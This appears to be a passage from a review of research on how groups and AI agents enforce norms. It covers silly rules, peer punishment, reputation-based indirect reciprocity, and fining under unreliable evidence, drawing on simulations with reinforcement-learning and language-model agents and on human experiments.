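Groups that could both send messages and fine contributed most. They earned 31 per cent more than groups that could only fine, whose members fined 5.7 times as often. At first, most of the effect came from the message. In rounds 11 to 15, contributions with messages alone were statistically no different from those with both. Compliance then fell in the groups that could not back the message with a fine. There were only 12 groups in each condition, and the fine-only groups had started about two tokens lower, so the true advantage of having both over fines alone may be smaller than the difference in the table.

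A player who contributes eight tokens and is fined cannot tell from the fine alone whether ten would have been enough or whether the others expect 20, but can learn the amount from the message. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model have to learn from examples what others expect, and their classifiers train for 50 to 100 million steps before Vinitsky and colleagues freeze them.

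## How arbitrary rules can help agents learn enforcement

Groups that learn norms from each other's punishments can settle on a rule that does them little good. In the Classifier Norm Model, for example, the agents filled their fields with blue berries that none of them preferred. Human groups also enforce such rules, often strictly. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, cite an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village.

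Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule silly if the group punishes people for breaking it even though breaking it harms nobody. The name refers only to the rule's material effects, and the people who follow it may care about it deeply. Silly rules take time to follow and effort to enforce, but two simulation studies suggest why groups that have them may still do at least as well as groups without them. In *Legible Normativity*, silly rules let members see whether enough of the others are still willing to punish. In a later study of reinforcement learners, the rules give agents practice in punishing.

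### Cheap evidence that others will punish

The agents in *Legible Normativity* already know how to punish, and each has to decide whether to stay in its group. Each group has 100 members, some of whom punish every violation while the rest never punish. In each period, the program pairs the members, draws a rule at random, and makes one member of each pair the potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses.

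Punishers give up a little payoff in every interaction to show that they are punishers, so members learn their partners' type whichever kind of rule applies. A member that leaves never returns and gets a payoff of 0 from then on.

Leaving aside the cost of signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share. Each member starts with an estimate, expressed as counts of imaginary past sightings of punishers and non-punishers, and adds every real sighting to these counts. A member that starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8 estimates the share of punishers at 60 per cent, but after meeting one non-punisher it lowers its estimate to 40 per cent (1.2 out of 3). A member that starts with 30 and 20 also estimates 60 per cent, but its estimate falls to half only after it has met ten more non-punishers than punishers.

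A member whose estimate has dropped to 40 per cent might still do well to stay and gather more evidence. If every rule is important, staying means an expected loss of 0.2 each time the member is the victim. If nine interactions in ten fall under silly rules, the expected loss per observation is a tenth as large. The model adds silly interactions to the important ones instead of replacing them, so the member also makes ten times as many observations in the same period.

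Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a limiting case of this. Let *d* be the share of interactions that fall under silly rules, and suppose signalling costs nothing. A member can stay for 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions, of which √(1 − *d*) are important on average, and then decide permanently whether to remain. At *d* = 0.99, the member watches ten interactions, of which an average of 0.1 are important, and at *d* = 0.9999 it watches 100, of which 0.01 are. As *d* approaches 1, the member therefore learns the share of punishers exactly and loses almost nothing in doing so.

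They then simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings, with signalling costs included:

| Members' starting estimate | True share of punishers | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, held firmly (30 and 20) | 60% | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling costs rise |
| 60%, held loosely (1.2 and 0.8) | 60% | Groups keep more members, if signalling is cheap |
| 60%, held loosely (1.2 and 0.8) | 40% | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

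The middle row represents a sound group whose members have lost confidence in each other. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75 per cent of such groups survived 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. The quick collapse in the bottom row is also a benefit, because members of a group in which most people don't punish are better off leaving.

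The top row shows how silly rules lower payoffs when nobody needs the information they provide. In a group with 60 per cent punishers, a member gains an average of 0.1 per important interaction, since it is the victim only half the time. If nine interactions in ten are silly, a punisher signals ten times for every important interaction. If each signal lowers its payoff by 0.02, it loses 0.2 to gain 0.1. Punishers then have the most reason to leave, and the group becomes less valuable to everyone else when they do.

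The argument assumes that the same agents punish every kind of violation, so seeing a member enforce a dress code is as informative as seeing them stop a theft. If people who enforce dress codes were no more likely than others to stop thieves, members would learn nothing useful from seeing silly rules enforced. The model also fixes which agents punish, so no agent can stop punishing to avoid the burden.

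Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether adding many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars in human traffic, could unsettle a group. People would have fewer chances to see rules enforced, so the effect might be much like that of reducing the number of silly rules.

### Practice in punishing

Reinforcement learners have to discover how to punish before they can do it reliably. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained populations of 12 agents, each with its own neural network. Eight agents at a time played episodes of 1,000 steps on a 33-by-12 grid. Agents saw only the pixels around them and began by acting at random.

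The grid contains berries of 24 colours, plentiful enough that agents don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points, but pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating one, an agent gets only 1 point for each further berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so the loss is hard to trace to the pink one. Agents also can't see who is poisoned. A taboo on pink berries would help agents avoid the poison without knowing its effect. Köster and colleagues compare this to the custom of soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which protects people's health even where they don't know why.

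Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a colour change that the other agents can see but it cannot. Any agent can fire a beam at any other, and a hit removes the mark.

| Target | Agent that fires | Target's loss | Effect on the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The first agent to hit a marked agent therefore gains nearly as much as it would from eating four berries. Eating a taboo berry earns 4 points and being hit loses 35, so even without the poison, eating the berry is a bad choice once the chance of being hit exceeds about 11 per cent.

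Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. Five populations had no taboos ("no rules"), 15 had a taboo on the poisonous berry ("important rule"), and 15 had that taboo plus one on a harmless berry ("silly rule").

### The order in which the skills appeared

Agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked players, and they learned this fastest when there were no rules. In the populations with taboos, agents then became better at hitting marked players, and successful punishments rose sharply. They started avoiding taboo berries only after that, and violations and punishments fell together. Populations without rules never learned to avoid the poison.

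Agents with the silly rule at first ate more taboo berries and punished each other more than agents with only one taboo. Their violations later fell faster, and they ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total, although they had two kinds to avoid. They also spent less time poisoned.

After the initial learning, populations with either set of rules earned more than those without rules, even counting the losses from punishment. Köster and colleagues compared the two sets over ten equal periods of training, about a billion steps in total. Populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

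Köster and colleagues also tested agents alone to see what each had learned. They put a copy of an agent in a room with only one berry or one marked player, switched off its learning, and measured how long it took to eat the berry or fire at the player, up to 30 steps. They repeated this with copies from 20 points in training. Agents from populations with the silly rule avoided the pink berry more and fired at the marked player sooner than agents trained with only the important rule.

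Populations that punished more in the first 200 million steps tended to avoid the poison better in the next 200 million. The table gives the correlations, each across 15 populations.

| Measure | Important rule | Silly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full game: early punishments and later time spent poisoned | −0.79 (*p* = 0.0004) | −0.39 (*p* = 0.15) |
| Empty room: early readiness to fire at a marked player and later readiness to eat the pink berry | −0.86 (*p* < 0.0001) | −0.46 (*p* = 0.085) |

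Neither correlation is statistically significant with the silly rule. One likely reason is that nearly all of these populations punished a lot and avoided the poison well, which leaves little variation to correlate. In a shared game, every agent's behaviour affects every other's, and Köster and colleagues present the tests in the empty room as a way to address this problem. The tests address it only partly, because a population that learned everything faster would both punish and avoid the poison earlier, even if neither caused the other. The comparison between conditions is better evidence because the experimenters chose which populations got the second taboo.

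### Why enforcement carries over to other rules

An agent punishes by spotting a marked player, chasing it, aiming and firing, whichever berry the player ate. An agent complies by recognising a particular colour before eating, and learning to avoid one colour does not teach it to avoid another. If agents choose berries at random, one berry in 24 produces a marked player under one taboo, and two in 24 do under two taboos. The silly rule therefore doubles the early opportunities to practise punishing but gives agents no extra practice in avoiding pink berries.

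The silly rule improves compliance indirectly, by helping agents learn to punish. Skilled punishers sanction nearly every violator quickly. Trial-and-error learners connect a loss with its cause more easily when the loss follows soon and reliably, so agents surrounded by skilled punishers learn faster which berries to avoid. Each punishment for eating the harmless berry reduces the group's total by 20 points, and poison reduces what an agent gets from each further berry by 3 points. The silly rule therefore makes up for these punishments if each one spares the group about seven berries eaten while poisoned.

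What agents learn by enforcing an arbitrary rule carries over to other rules largely because violators are marked. All violators look alike, so an agent can punish without knowing what the violator did. Without the mark, agents would have to recognise the violation itself, and that knowledge is as specific to each rule as compliance is. Chasing and aiming would still carry over, but they matter only where punishing takes skill, which it hardly does on a website where users report each other with one click.

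Désilets and colleagues found a similar transfer in people, but their participants were answering a questionnaire, which involves no skill in punishing.

### How far the result reaches

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier version of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) report that some populations with one taboo learned to fire only at marked players but later went back to hitting unmarked ones, which loses the group 55 points each time. No population with two taboos did so. This stability may be a lasting benefit of the silly rule, although such relapses are common in reinforcement learning with neural networks and their cause here is unknown.

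The 2020 version also varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the poison's delay from 50 to 150 steps. The silly rule tended to help more with more players, more colours and longer delays, as Köster and colleagues had predicted. But the pattern was uneven, and there were only about seven populations for each combination of settings and rules. The benefit was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment, so the main result may overstate how much silly rules would help groups of other sizes.

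Even in the main experiment, the gain in reward was temporary. Populations with only the important rule caught up, and after that the silly rule brought no measurable gain to offset the reward agents lost by enforcing it. The silly rule therefore looks more like a training aid than a permanent institution, yet human groups keep silly rules for centuries. This may be because human groups always contain children and newcomers who are still learning to enforce rules. Köster and colleagues did not test this, since their 12 agents all started together and none was replaced.

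The agents also did not have to solve the hardest problem of peer punishment, second-order free-riding, because the game gives 15 points to whoever hits a marked player. Without that reward, an agent would always lose 20 points by punishing. This was the case in the condition with no rules, and agents there soon stopped firing. Köster and colleagues call the reward "hefty" and say they have not shown that punishment will evolve, only that agents learn sooner that punishing earns points when there are more rules to enforce. They suggest that agents might also learn to punish non-punishers if the game marked them too, but they did not test this.

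The agents are also told what counts as a violation. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare acts unlawful and ordinary citizens enforced the law. In other settings, agents may first have to find out whose declarations count. In Sarkar and colleagues' simulated village, for example, agents had to work out which chieftain to obey.

The important rule in this experiment is also unusual because breaking it harms only the agent that eats the berry. In *Legible Normativity*, a rule is important only if keeping it benefits somebody else. The poison taboo addresses a lack of knowledge rather than a social dilemma, so an agent that knows which berry is poisonous has no reason to break it. Practice in punishing might also help agents enforce rules that members gain by breaking, such as fishing quotas, since the skills would be the same, but the experiment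 does not show this.

### Other reasons for silly rules

Silly rules can help a group, but groups may not have them for that reason, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge. They mention two older explanations. Silly rules may be easy ways to signal who belongs to a group, or they may survive because people cannot tell which of their inherited rules matter and so keep them all. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, norms come from conventional patterns of sanctioning, and since conventions can be arbitrary, norms can be too. Silly rules would then appear wherever people sanction each other, whether or not the rules helped.

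People also follow arbitrary rules without anyone punishing them. *Why people follow rules* reports online experiments with 14,034 participants, in which 55 to 70 per cent obeyed an arbitrary, costly rule in the baseline condition, although they were alone and anonymous and breaking it hurt nobody. Respect for rules and beliefs about what others expect explained most of this compliance. Köster's agents have neither and comply only because others might punish them. A human group may therefore need less practice in punishing to reach the same level of compliance.

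People who follow silly rules may also be more likely to cooperate. In a laboratory experiment, researchers measured how closely people followed an arbitrary and costly rule, then grouped them accordingly without telling them. The groups of rule-followers sustained cooperation in a repeated social dilemma. *Legible Normativity* makes a different argument, that silly rules help members learn how many others will punish.

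### Language models and silly rules

Researchers have since used silly rules to test language models, because a model cannot have learned a made-up rule from its training data. Wynn and colleagues used 48 of them, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", and Li and colleagues used 50. Neither study included an important rule that a silly one might have helped the group enforce, so neither tests the claims of Hadfield-Menell or Köster.

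The argument from practice probably applies less to language-model agents, which can usually punish by naming a target and don't normally change between rounds. The argument from information could still apply, because a silly rule would add to the agent's record of who punished whom without anyone suffering a real violation.

Li and colleagues tested whether skills carry over from one arbitrary rule to another. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of their rules and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family of rules, such as rules about which areas agents may enter. The untrained model never completed its task without breaking the rule. Training it to choose permissible moves raised its success rate only to 2 per cent, or one test in 51, which fits the idea that compliance has to be learned afresh for each rule. Training it only to judge whether another agent's move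 broke the rule, which is closer to enforcement, brought no improvement. Training it on both raised success to 13.7 per cent, or seven tests in 51.

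## Reputation and exclusion as punishment

In most of the models so far, punishers gave up tokens, points or time. An agent can also punish by withholding help, which saves it something. For example, neighbours may stop lending tools to somebody who never returns them. Researchers study such refusals with the donation game, in which a donor chooses whether to give up *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, a donor who refuses keeps 1 and the recipient misses out on 5, whereas the peer punisher in the public goods example had to give up 5 to take away 15.

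The game draws new pairs every round, so the recipient will probably never be able to return the favour, and a donor who considers only this encounter will refuse to help. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that helping can still benefit the donor if donors favour recipients who have helped others, which is called indirect reciprocity. An agent that refuses without good reason gets a bad reputation, and others then refuse to help it.

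### How observers judge a refusal

Refusing to help a defector can leave the refuser worse off by damaging its own reputation. Whether it does depends on the assessment rule, which observers use to assign a good or bad reputation based on an action. A first-order rule considers only the donor's action, helping or refusing. A second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule adds the donor's own reputation before the act.

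Suppose agent A has a bad reputation because it refused to help somebody in good standing. Agent B is then asked to help A and refuses. Under image scoring, a first-order rule, B's refusal gives B a bad reputation too. B saves 1 by refusing, but the next donor will refuse B, so B loses 5. Agents that care only about their own payoff will therefore help A, and A goes unpunished. Dasgupta and Musolesi give this as the reason image scoring is unstable. Second-order free-riding returns because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

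*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes a second-order rule without this problem. Donors earn a good reputation by helping good recipients or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. B keeps its good standing, which it would have lost by helping A. The table compares four rules. Its last column gives the share of agents in good standing when all agents try to help the good and refuse the bad, but 1 per cent of attempts to help fail by accident and observers reverse 1 per cent of their judgments. Smit and Santos (2024) use these error rates in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*.

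| Rule | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Agents in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad | good | bad | 34% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | bad | 34% |
| Simple standing | bad | good | good | 98% |
| Stern judging | bad | bad | good | 98% |

All four rules approve of helping a recipient with a good reputation. But under image scoring and shunning, a donor who refuses to help a recipient with a bad reputation also gets a bad reputation. Bad reputations therefore spread to two thirds of the population, even though no agent set out to cheat.

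In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all third-order rules, each combined with every possible way of acting on reputations. They looked for combinations that produce full cooperation and that no rare alternative strategy can invade. They found eight, now known as the leading eight. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list what these have in common in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*:

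- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good donors can refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors become good again by helping a good recipient.

The leading eight social norms differ in how they judge donors who help bad recipients and in how they treat a bad donor who meets a bad recipient. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

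### What a good reputation is worth

Nowak and Sigmund found that indirect reciprocity requires donors to know a recipient's reputation with a probability *q* greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the recipient. This condition is easy to derive if donors help recipients they know nothing about. A recipient in good standing then always gets help, while one in bad standing gets it only if the donor doesn't know its reputation. A good reputation therefore raises an agent's expected payoff by *q* × *b* each time it is a recipient. Under simple standing or stern judging, a reputation lasts until the agent's next turn as donor, and if both roles are equally likely, the agent is a recipient once on average before then. Helping is therefore worthwhile if *q* × *b* is greater than *c*, which means *q* must be greater than *c*/*b*. With a cost of 1 and a benefit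 of 5, donors must know the recipient's reputation more than 20% of the time.

Glynatsi and colleagues derive a similar condition for the case where donors know every reputation but some reputations are wrong. Under simple standing and stern judging, helping is stable if

(1 − 2*m*) × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *d*) > *c*/*b*,

where *m* is the chance that observers assign the opposite of the correct reputation, *f* the chance that intended help fails, and *d* the chance that a refusal passes for help. If each of these is 10 per cent, the left side is 0.648, and the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost.

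Dasgupta and Musolesi state that reputation and partner choice work in small groups but have a negligible effect in larger ones. This may be because a donor in a large group is less likely to have heard of the recipient, which lowers *q*. A platform that shows everyone's record could keep *q* high in a group of any size.

Glynatsi and colleagues also let donors fine a recipient instead of merely refusing help. If donors fine agents in bad standing, a good reputation becomes more valuable, because it protects its owner from the fine as well as the loss of help. But fining also lowers the donor's own payoff, so it is stable only if observers think less of donors who merely refuse, which amounts to a metanorm that works through reputation.

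### Why refusal avoids second-order free-riding

Reputation can also support contributions to a public good, as Panchanathan and Boyd model in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004). Group members first decide whether to contribute to a common project, then help each other over many periods. In one example, a group has 100 members and contributing costs 5. In each later period, one member is in need, and every other member can give that member 2 at a cost of 1. There are 20 such periods on average, and intended help fails 5 per cent of the time.

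Defectors neither contribute nor help, cooperators contribute and help everybody, and shunners contribute but help only members in good standing. A member who didn't contribute is in bad standing for life. A contributor who fails to help a member in good standing is in bad standing only until it next helps someone.

Shunners earn more than cooperators because they keep the 1 that cooperators spend on members in bad standing, without damaging their own reputation. Accidental defections put punishers at a disadvantage under peer punishment, but here accidents help shunners by creating chances to refuse help and save money. The group still loses, since each refusal saves the refuser 1 but denies the recipient 2.

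Once shunners are common, defectors cannot invade as long as contributing costs less than the mutual aid is worth. In the example, the aid is worth about 18 and contributing costs 5. This condition does not depend on the value of the project itself, so shunners would enforce a useless contribution that cost 17 just as reliably. Panchanathan and Boyd point out that exclusion can also maintain harmful norms. It could therefore keep a pointless rule in force at no cost to the enforcers.

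Shunning is much harder to establish than to maintain. Panchanathan and Boyd considered a few shunners in a population whose members already help each other but don't require contributions. The shunners regard the others as bad for not contributing and refuse to help them. The others see no reason for these refusals, so they put the shunners in bad standing and refuse them in turn. Shunners then lose most of the benefits of mutual aid, and they lose more the longer mutual aid lasts. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance or competition between groups might establish shunning.

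*Human cooperation*, a published comment on the model, objects that it leaves out agents who accept aid but don't give any. A contributor who never helps would be such an agent, but under the model's own rules it would lose its good standing the first time it refused to help a member in good standing. From then on, it would forgo 2 in aid for every 1 it saved by not helping.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to watch and judge what everyone does. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) note in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* that when this is costly, agents who rely on others' judgments without paying for them can undermine cooperation. Their solution is to give a bad reputation in advance to anyone who doesn't pay for the assessment system, much as a punishment fund can fine those who don't pay into it.

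### When observers disagree

The leading eight assume that everybody agrees on who is good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption and gives every agent its own record of the others. In the main simulations, each of 50 agents sees 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misreads 5 per cent of those, mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. Schmid's thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), also presents these simulations.

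Suppose B misperceives what C did and considers C bad, while everyone else considers C good. B refuses to help C, and the others, who see an unjustified refusal, mark B as bad. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient always reach opposite verdicts on the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses, because one thinks it should have helped and the other thinks it should have refused. Simple standing spreads less disagreement, because all observers approve of a donor who helps and only refusals can divide them.

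Hilbe and colleagues had each of the leading eight strategies compete with agents who always help and agents who never do. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1 to the helper.

| Rule | Share of time the population follows it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% | Agents rarely help more than 65% of the time |
| Staying, and one unnamed rule | 24% and 30% | Agents who never help dominate most of the time |
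| Judging | 50% | Followers consider everybody bad and never help |
| Simple standing, stern judging and two unnamed rules | under 1% each | Agents who never help take over |

The four rules in the last row approve when one bad agent refuses to help another, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of all three types, followers of simple standing considered 31 per cent of the defectors good. Followers of stern judging considered half of the defectors and half of their fellow followers good, so their judgments were no better than chance.

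*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) disputes the general conclusion, finding that some rules eliminate disagreement over time and sustain cooperation even with private judgments, provided interactions last long enough. How long agents interact before they change strategies may therefore matter as much as the rule.

Schmid examines three repairs, including random leniency and numerical scores. Leniency lowered cooperation under all eight rules, because each act of leniency is private and creates a new disagreement. Replacing the two labels with a numerical score worked much better. Observers add or subtract points and consider an agent good if its score is above a threshold, so one misperceived act seldom changes their opinion. With scores, four of the leading eight supported high cooperation even when errors were common. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize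 indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* develops this approach.

The third repair, Generous Scoring, goes back to judging donors only by what they did, so disagreements about a recipient's reputation cannot affect the donor's. A donor who helps counts as good, and one who refuses still counts as good with a certain probability, which is 1 − *c*/*b* if observers make no errors. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, this is 80 per cent. A refusal then saves the donor 1 but loses them 5 one time in five, so helping and refusing have the same expected payoff. No other strategy can do better in a population that uses Generous Scoring. But agents who always help do equally well, so they can spread by drift, just as plain contributors can among peer punishers.

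### Learning to use reputations

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether reinforcement learners discover for themselves that a good reputation is worth having. Ten learners played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, with 200 encounters in each of 10,000 episodes, while the program assigned public reputations by stern judging. When the benefit of cooperation was ten times the cost, the learners reached about 40 per cent cooperation. When it was five times the cost, they cooperated hardly more than under a rule that labelled everybody bad, although evolutionary models of the same game predict about 70 per cent cooperation.

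The learners failed because a good reputation helps an agent only if others act on it. When most learners ignore reputations, each does best by ignoring them too, so refusing everyone becomes stable. Anastassacos and colleagues added agents that always helped the good and refused the bad. Once these made up about 20 per cent of the population, the rest reliably learned the same strategy. Rewarding learners partly for how well their strategy would do against itself also helped, but some then learned the reverse rule, helping agents labelled bad and refusing those labelled good.

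Anastassacos and colleagues also made the learners assign the reputations, with no reward for judging well. Even when half the population were fixed agents, learners cooperated only 30 per cent of the time. Adding the extra reward raised cooperation to 80 per cent, and in three quarters of cases the learners settled on image scoring. This rule is unstable, but it probably survived because the fixed agents kept refusing to help recipients with bad reputations, regardless of how this affected their own.

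Smit and Santos studied 50 learners in a donation game with public reputations. They made learning easier by automatically crediting any help a learner received to its own last decision as a donor. With a benefit of ten times the cost, several rules that support cooperation in theory did much worse among the learners, while stern judging did only slightly worse. At lower benefits, even stern judging's success depended on how many learners started out cooperative.

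Stern judging is one of the best rules for learners when reputations are public but one of the worst when they are private. This is because, in each situation, only one of the two acts earns the donor a good reputation. Learners therefore get a clear signal, but an observer who is wrong about the recipient will always be wrong about the donor.

Learning agents can also come to track reputations without being given a rule for it. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) trained agents that shared in each other's rewards to a random degree and were told only roughly how much. They developed a form of reputation system only if they were uncertain about these shares and often trained against earlier versions of the other agents. The uncertainty gives an agent a reason to study how a partner has behaved, since it can't otherwise tell whether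 the partner gains from helping.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, Kevin McKee and colleagues instead built in a concern for reputation by giving agents in the river-cleaning game an extra reward for being seen to contribute. The agents learned to take turns cleaning instead of each keeping to its own territory, and groups of people playing the game did too. Like the bonus for punishing in the Classifier Norm Model, this motive was built in, so the result shows how it affects a group but not how it arises.

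Partner choice needs less of this help, since an agent that picks a cooperative partner benefits in the next game. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe an earlier experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learners could see what potential partners had last done in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The learners came to prefer partners who had cooperated, and cooperation emerged. But a defector can easily exploit a record of one act by cooperating once to attract a partner and then defecting.

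### Language models that see each other's record

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested language-model agents in a donation game in 2024. Donors saw a record of how the recipient had treated others, and the most successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cooperated more than those of GPT-4o. All the agents saw an accurate record, so the experiment did not test whether they could agree on whom to trust.

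In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents gossip publicly and no two meet more than once, so they cannot return favours directly. The paper argues that self-interested agents will help under these conditions only if they expect that helping will lead others to help them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) lets agents both gossip and cut ties, and reports that cooperative agents formed clusters while exploitative ones became isolated.

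Gossip may be enough to raise contributions without exclusion. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated a human experiment in which people contributed more when they could gossip about group members and exclude them than when they could only gossip. With one design of language-model agent, contributions rose over time in both conditions, with no significant difference between them. In another set of runs, with five groups of 24 agents per condition, adding exclusion raised contributions significantly, as it had among people. Since the effect of exclusion depended on the experimental setup, a single successful replication is weak evidence that language-model agents in general respond to the threat of exclusion.

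Language models can also act as the judges. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested how 21 models evaluate people who had helped or refused others. The models largely agreed that helping someone in good standing is good, but disagreed about helping someone in bad standing. The leading eight norms differ on this too. In simulations based on the models' judgments, these differences changed how much people cooperated.

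*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that models are too forgiving as judges to be relied on to prevent exploitation in the long run. In the setting it studies, agents decide whether to contribute to a group, and every stable cooperative strategy has them contribute only if everyone in the group has a good reputation. Good agents therefore lose the benefits of cooperation when they are grouped with a bad one. If 5 per cent of agents have bad reputations, a good agent will have at least one bad partner about 10 per cent of the time in a random group of three, and about 19 per cent of the time in a group of five.

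### Who gets shut out for good

Groups also need a policy for strangers. Panchanathan and Boyd start everybody in good standing, and *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), a model of reinforcement learners, has agents treat a partner as good when they can't see its reputation. If strangers are always good and agents can change names freely, a defector can save 1 by refusing to help, then start again under a new name. Putting strangers in bad standing removes this advantage, but honest newcomers then get no help until they have helped somebody. In the donation game they miss one occasion for help on average, and so lose 5. That loss may be reasonable, provided newcomers get a chance to help somebody.

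Under random matching, agents in bad standing still get turns as donors, which guarantees them a chance to repair their reputations. Under partner choice, an agent with a bad reputation or none can't improve its standing if nobody picks it, and a false accusation then excludes it as effectively as a true one. Checking how reliable accusers are would prevent some of these cases, and forgiving a first offence would prevent others. A group could also assign some partners at random, which would let excluded agents show how they behave now.

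How long exclusion lasts also depends on the assessment rule. Under stern judging, a bad agent can recover in a single turn as donor, whether the recipient is good or bad. Under shunning, it can recover only by helping a good recipient, and when two thirds of the population are bad, it waits an average of three turns to meet one. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, bad standing is permanent, but it affects only deliberate free riders because nobody fails to contribute by accident. They say their results do not depend on this permanence. If members failed by accident in 1% of turns and each failure led to permanent exclusion, half the honest members would be excluded after 69 turns.

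Private judgments can exclude agents permanently even when the rule allows them to regain a good reputation. Schmid shows that a population can split into two camps, each of which considers its own members good and the other's bad. Under four of the leading eight, including stern judging, the split is permanent unless new errors disturb it. Members of each camp refuse to cooperate with the other camp and approve of each other for doing so.

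Group labels can have the same effect without any error. Smit and Santos divided their population into a majority of 45 agents and a minority of five, and let assessment rules treat dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. Some rules that made this distinction produced a stable state in which the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. When the majority helped nobody, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority could still cooperate when the minority helped nobody. Smit and Santos cite a 2017 field experiment on Airbnb by Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky as a real case of group identity affecting decisions on a platform with reputations. Hosts in the experiment were 16 per cent less likely to accept guests with distinctly African American names.

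## Mistaken punishment, retaliation and forgiveness

Agents that fine others or refuse to help them act on what they believe those others did, and some of these beliefs are wrong. Suppose that in the public goods example the other members detect a defector 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a contributor 10 per cent of the time. If everyone they accuse pays a fine of *F* tokens, a defector loses 0.9*F* on average and a contributor loses 0.1*F*. Defecting gains 12 tokens, so the fine deters only if

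0.9*F* − 0.1*F* > 12, or *F* > 15.

With a fine of 15, defecting was a loss under perfect observation, but now it breaks even. Each punishment point removes three tokens, so the next higher fine is 18.

With a fine of 18 tokens, a contributor loses an average of 1.8 tokens a round to false accusations. Punishers also pay a third of each fine they impose. If all four members contribute, they make an average of 0.4 false accusations a round, which cost the accused members a total of 7.2 tokens and the punishers 2.4. Each member ends the round with an average of 29.6 tokens instead of 32, so mistakes use up a fifth of the gain from cooperating.

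Less reliable evidence also requires a heavier fine, so the loss grows faster than the error rate. If members mistake cooperators for defectors 20 per cent of the time, and defectors for cooperators equally often, the fine has to be 20 and each member loses 5.3 tokens a round. At 30 per cent, the fine has to be 30 and each member loses 12 tokens, which wipes out the entire gain from cooperation.

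### What people do with unreliable evidence

Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, tested this with the same game, played for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received a private signal of what every other player had contributed. Depending on the group, the signals were right 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time and otherwise showed a random number. All players knew how reliable the signals were. The table includes groups that could not fine anyone, and its last column gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that players earned.

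| Condition | Opportunities used to punish | Average contribution | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines, signals always right | 12.8% | 16.8 | 56% |
| Fines, signals 90% right | 17.5% | 16.4 | 46% |
| Fines, signals 50% right | 25.2% | 11.3 | 10% |
| No fines, signals always right | – | 9.2 | 46% |
| No fines, signals 50% right | – | 8.8 | 44% |

Grechenig and colleagues found that players punished more often, though a little more lightly each time, when they might be punishing the wrong person. The researchers had expected them to punish less. With signals that were 90 per cent accurate, contributions hardly fell, but groups did no better than those without punishment.

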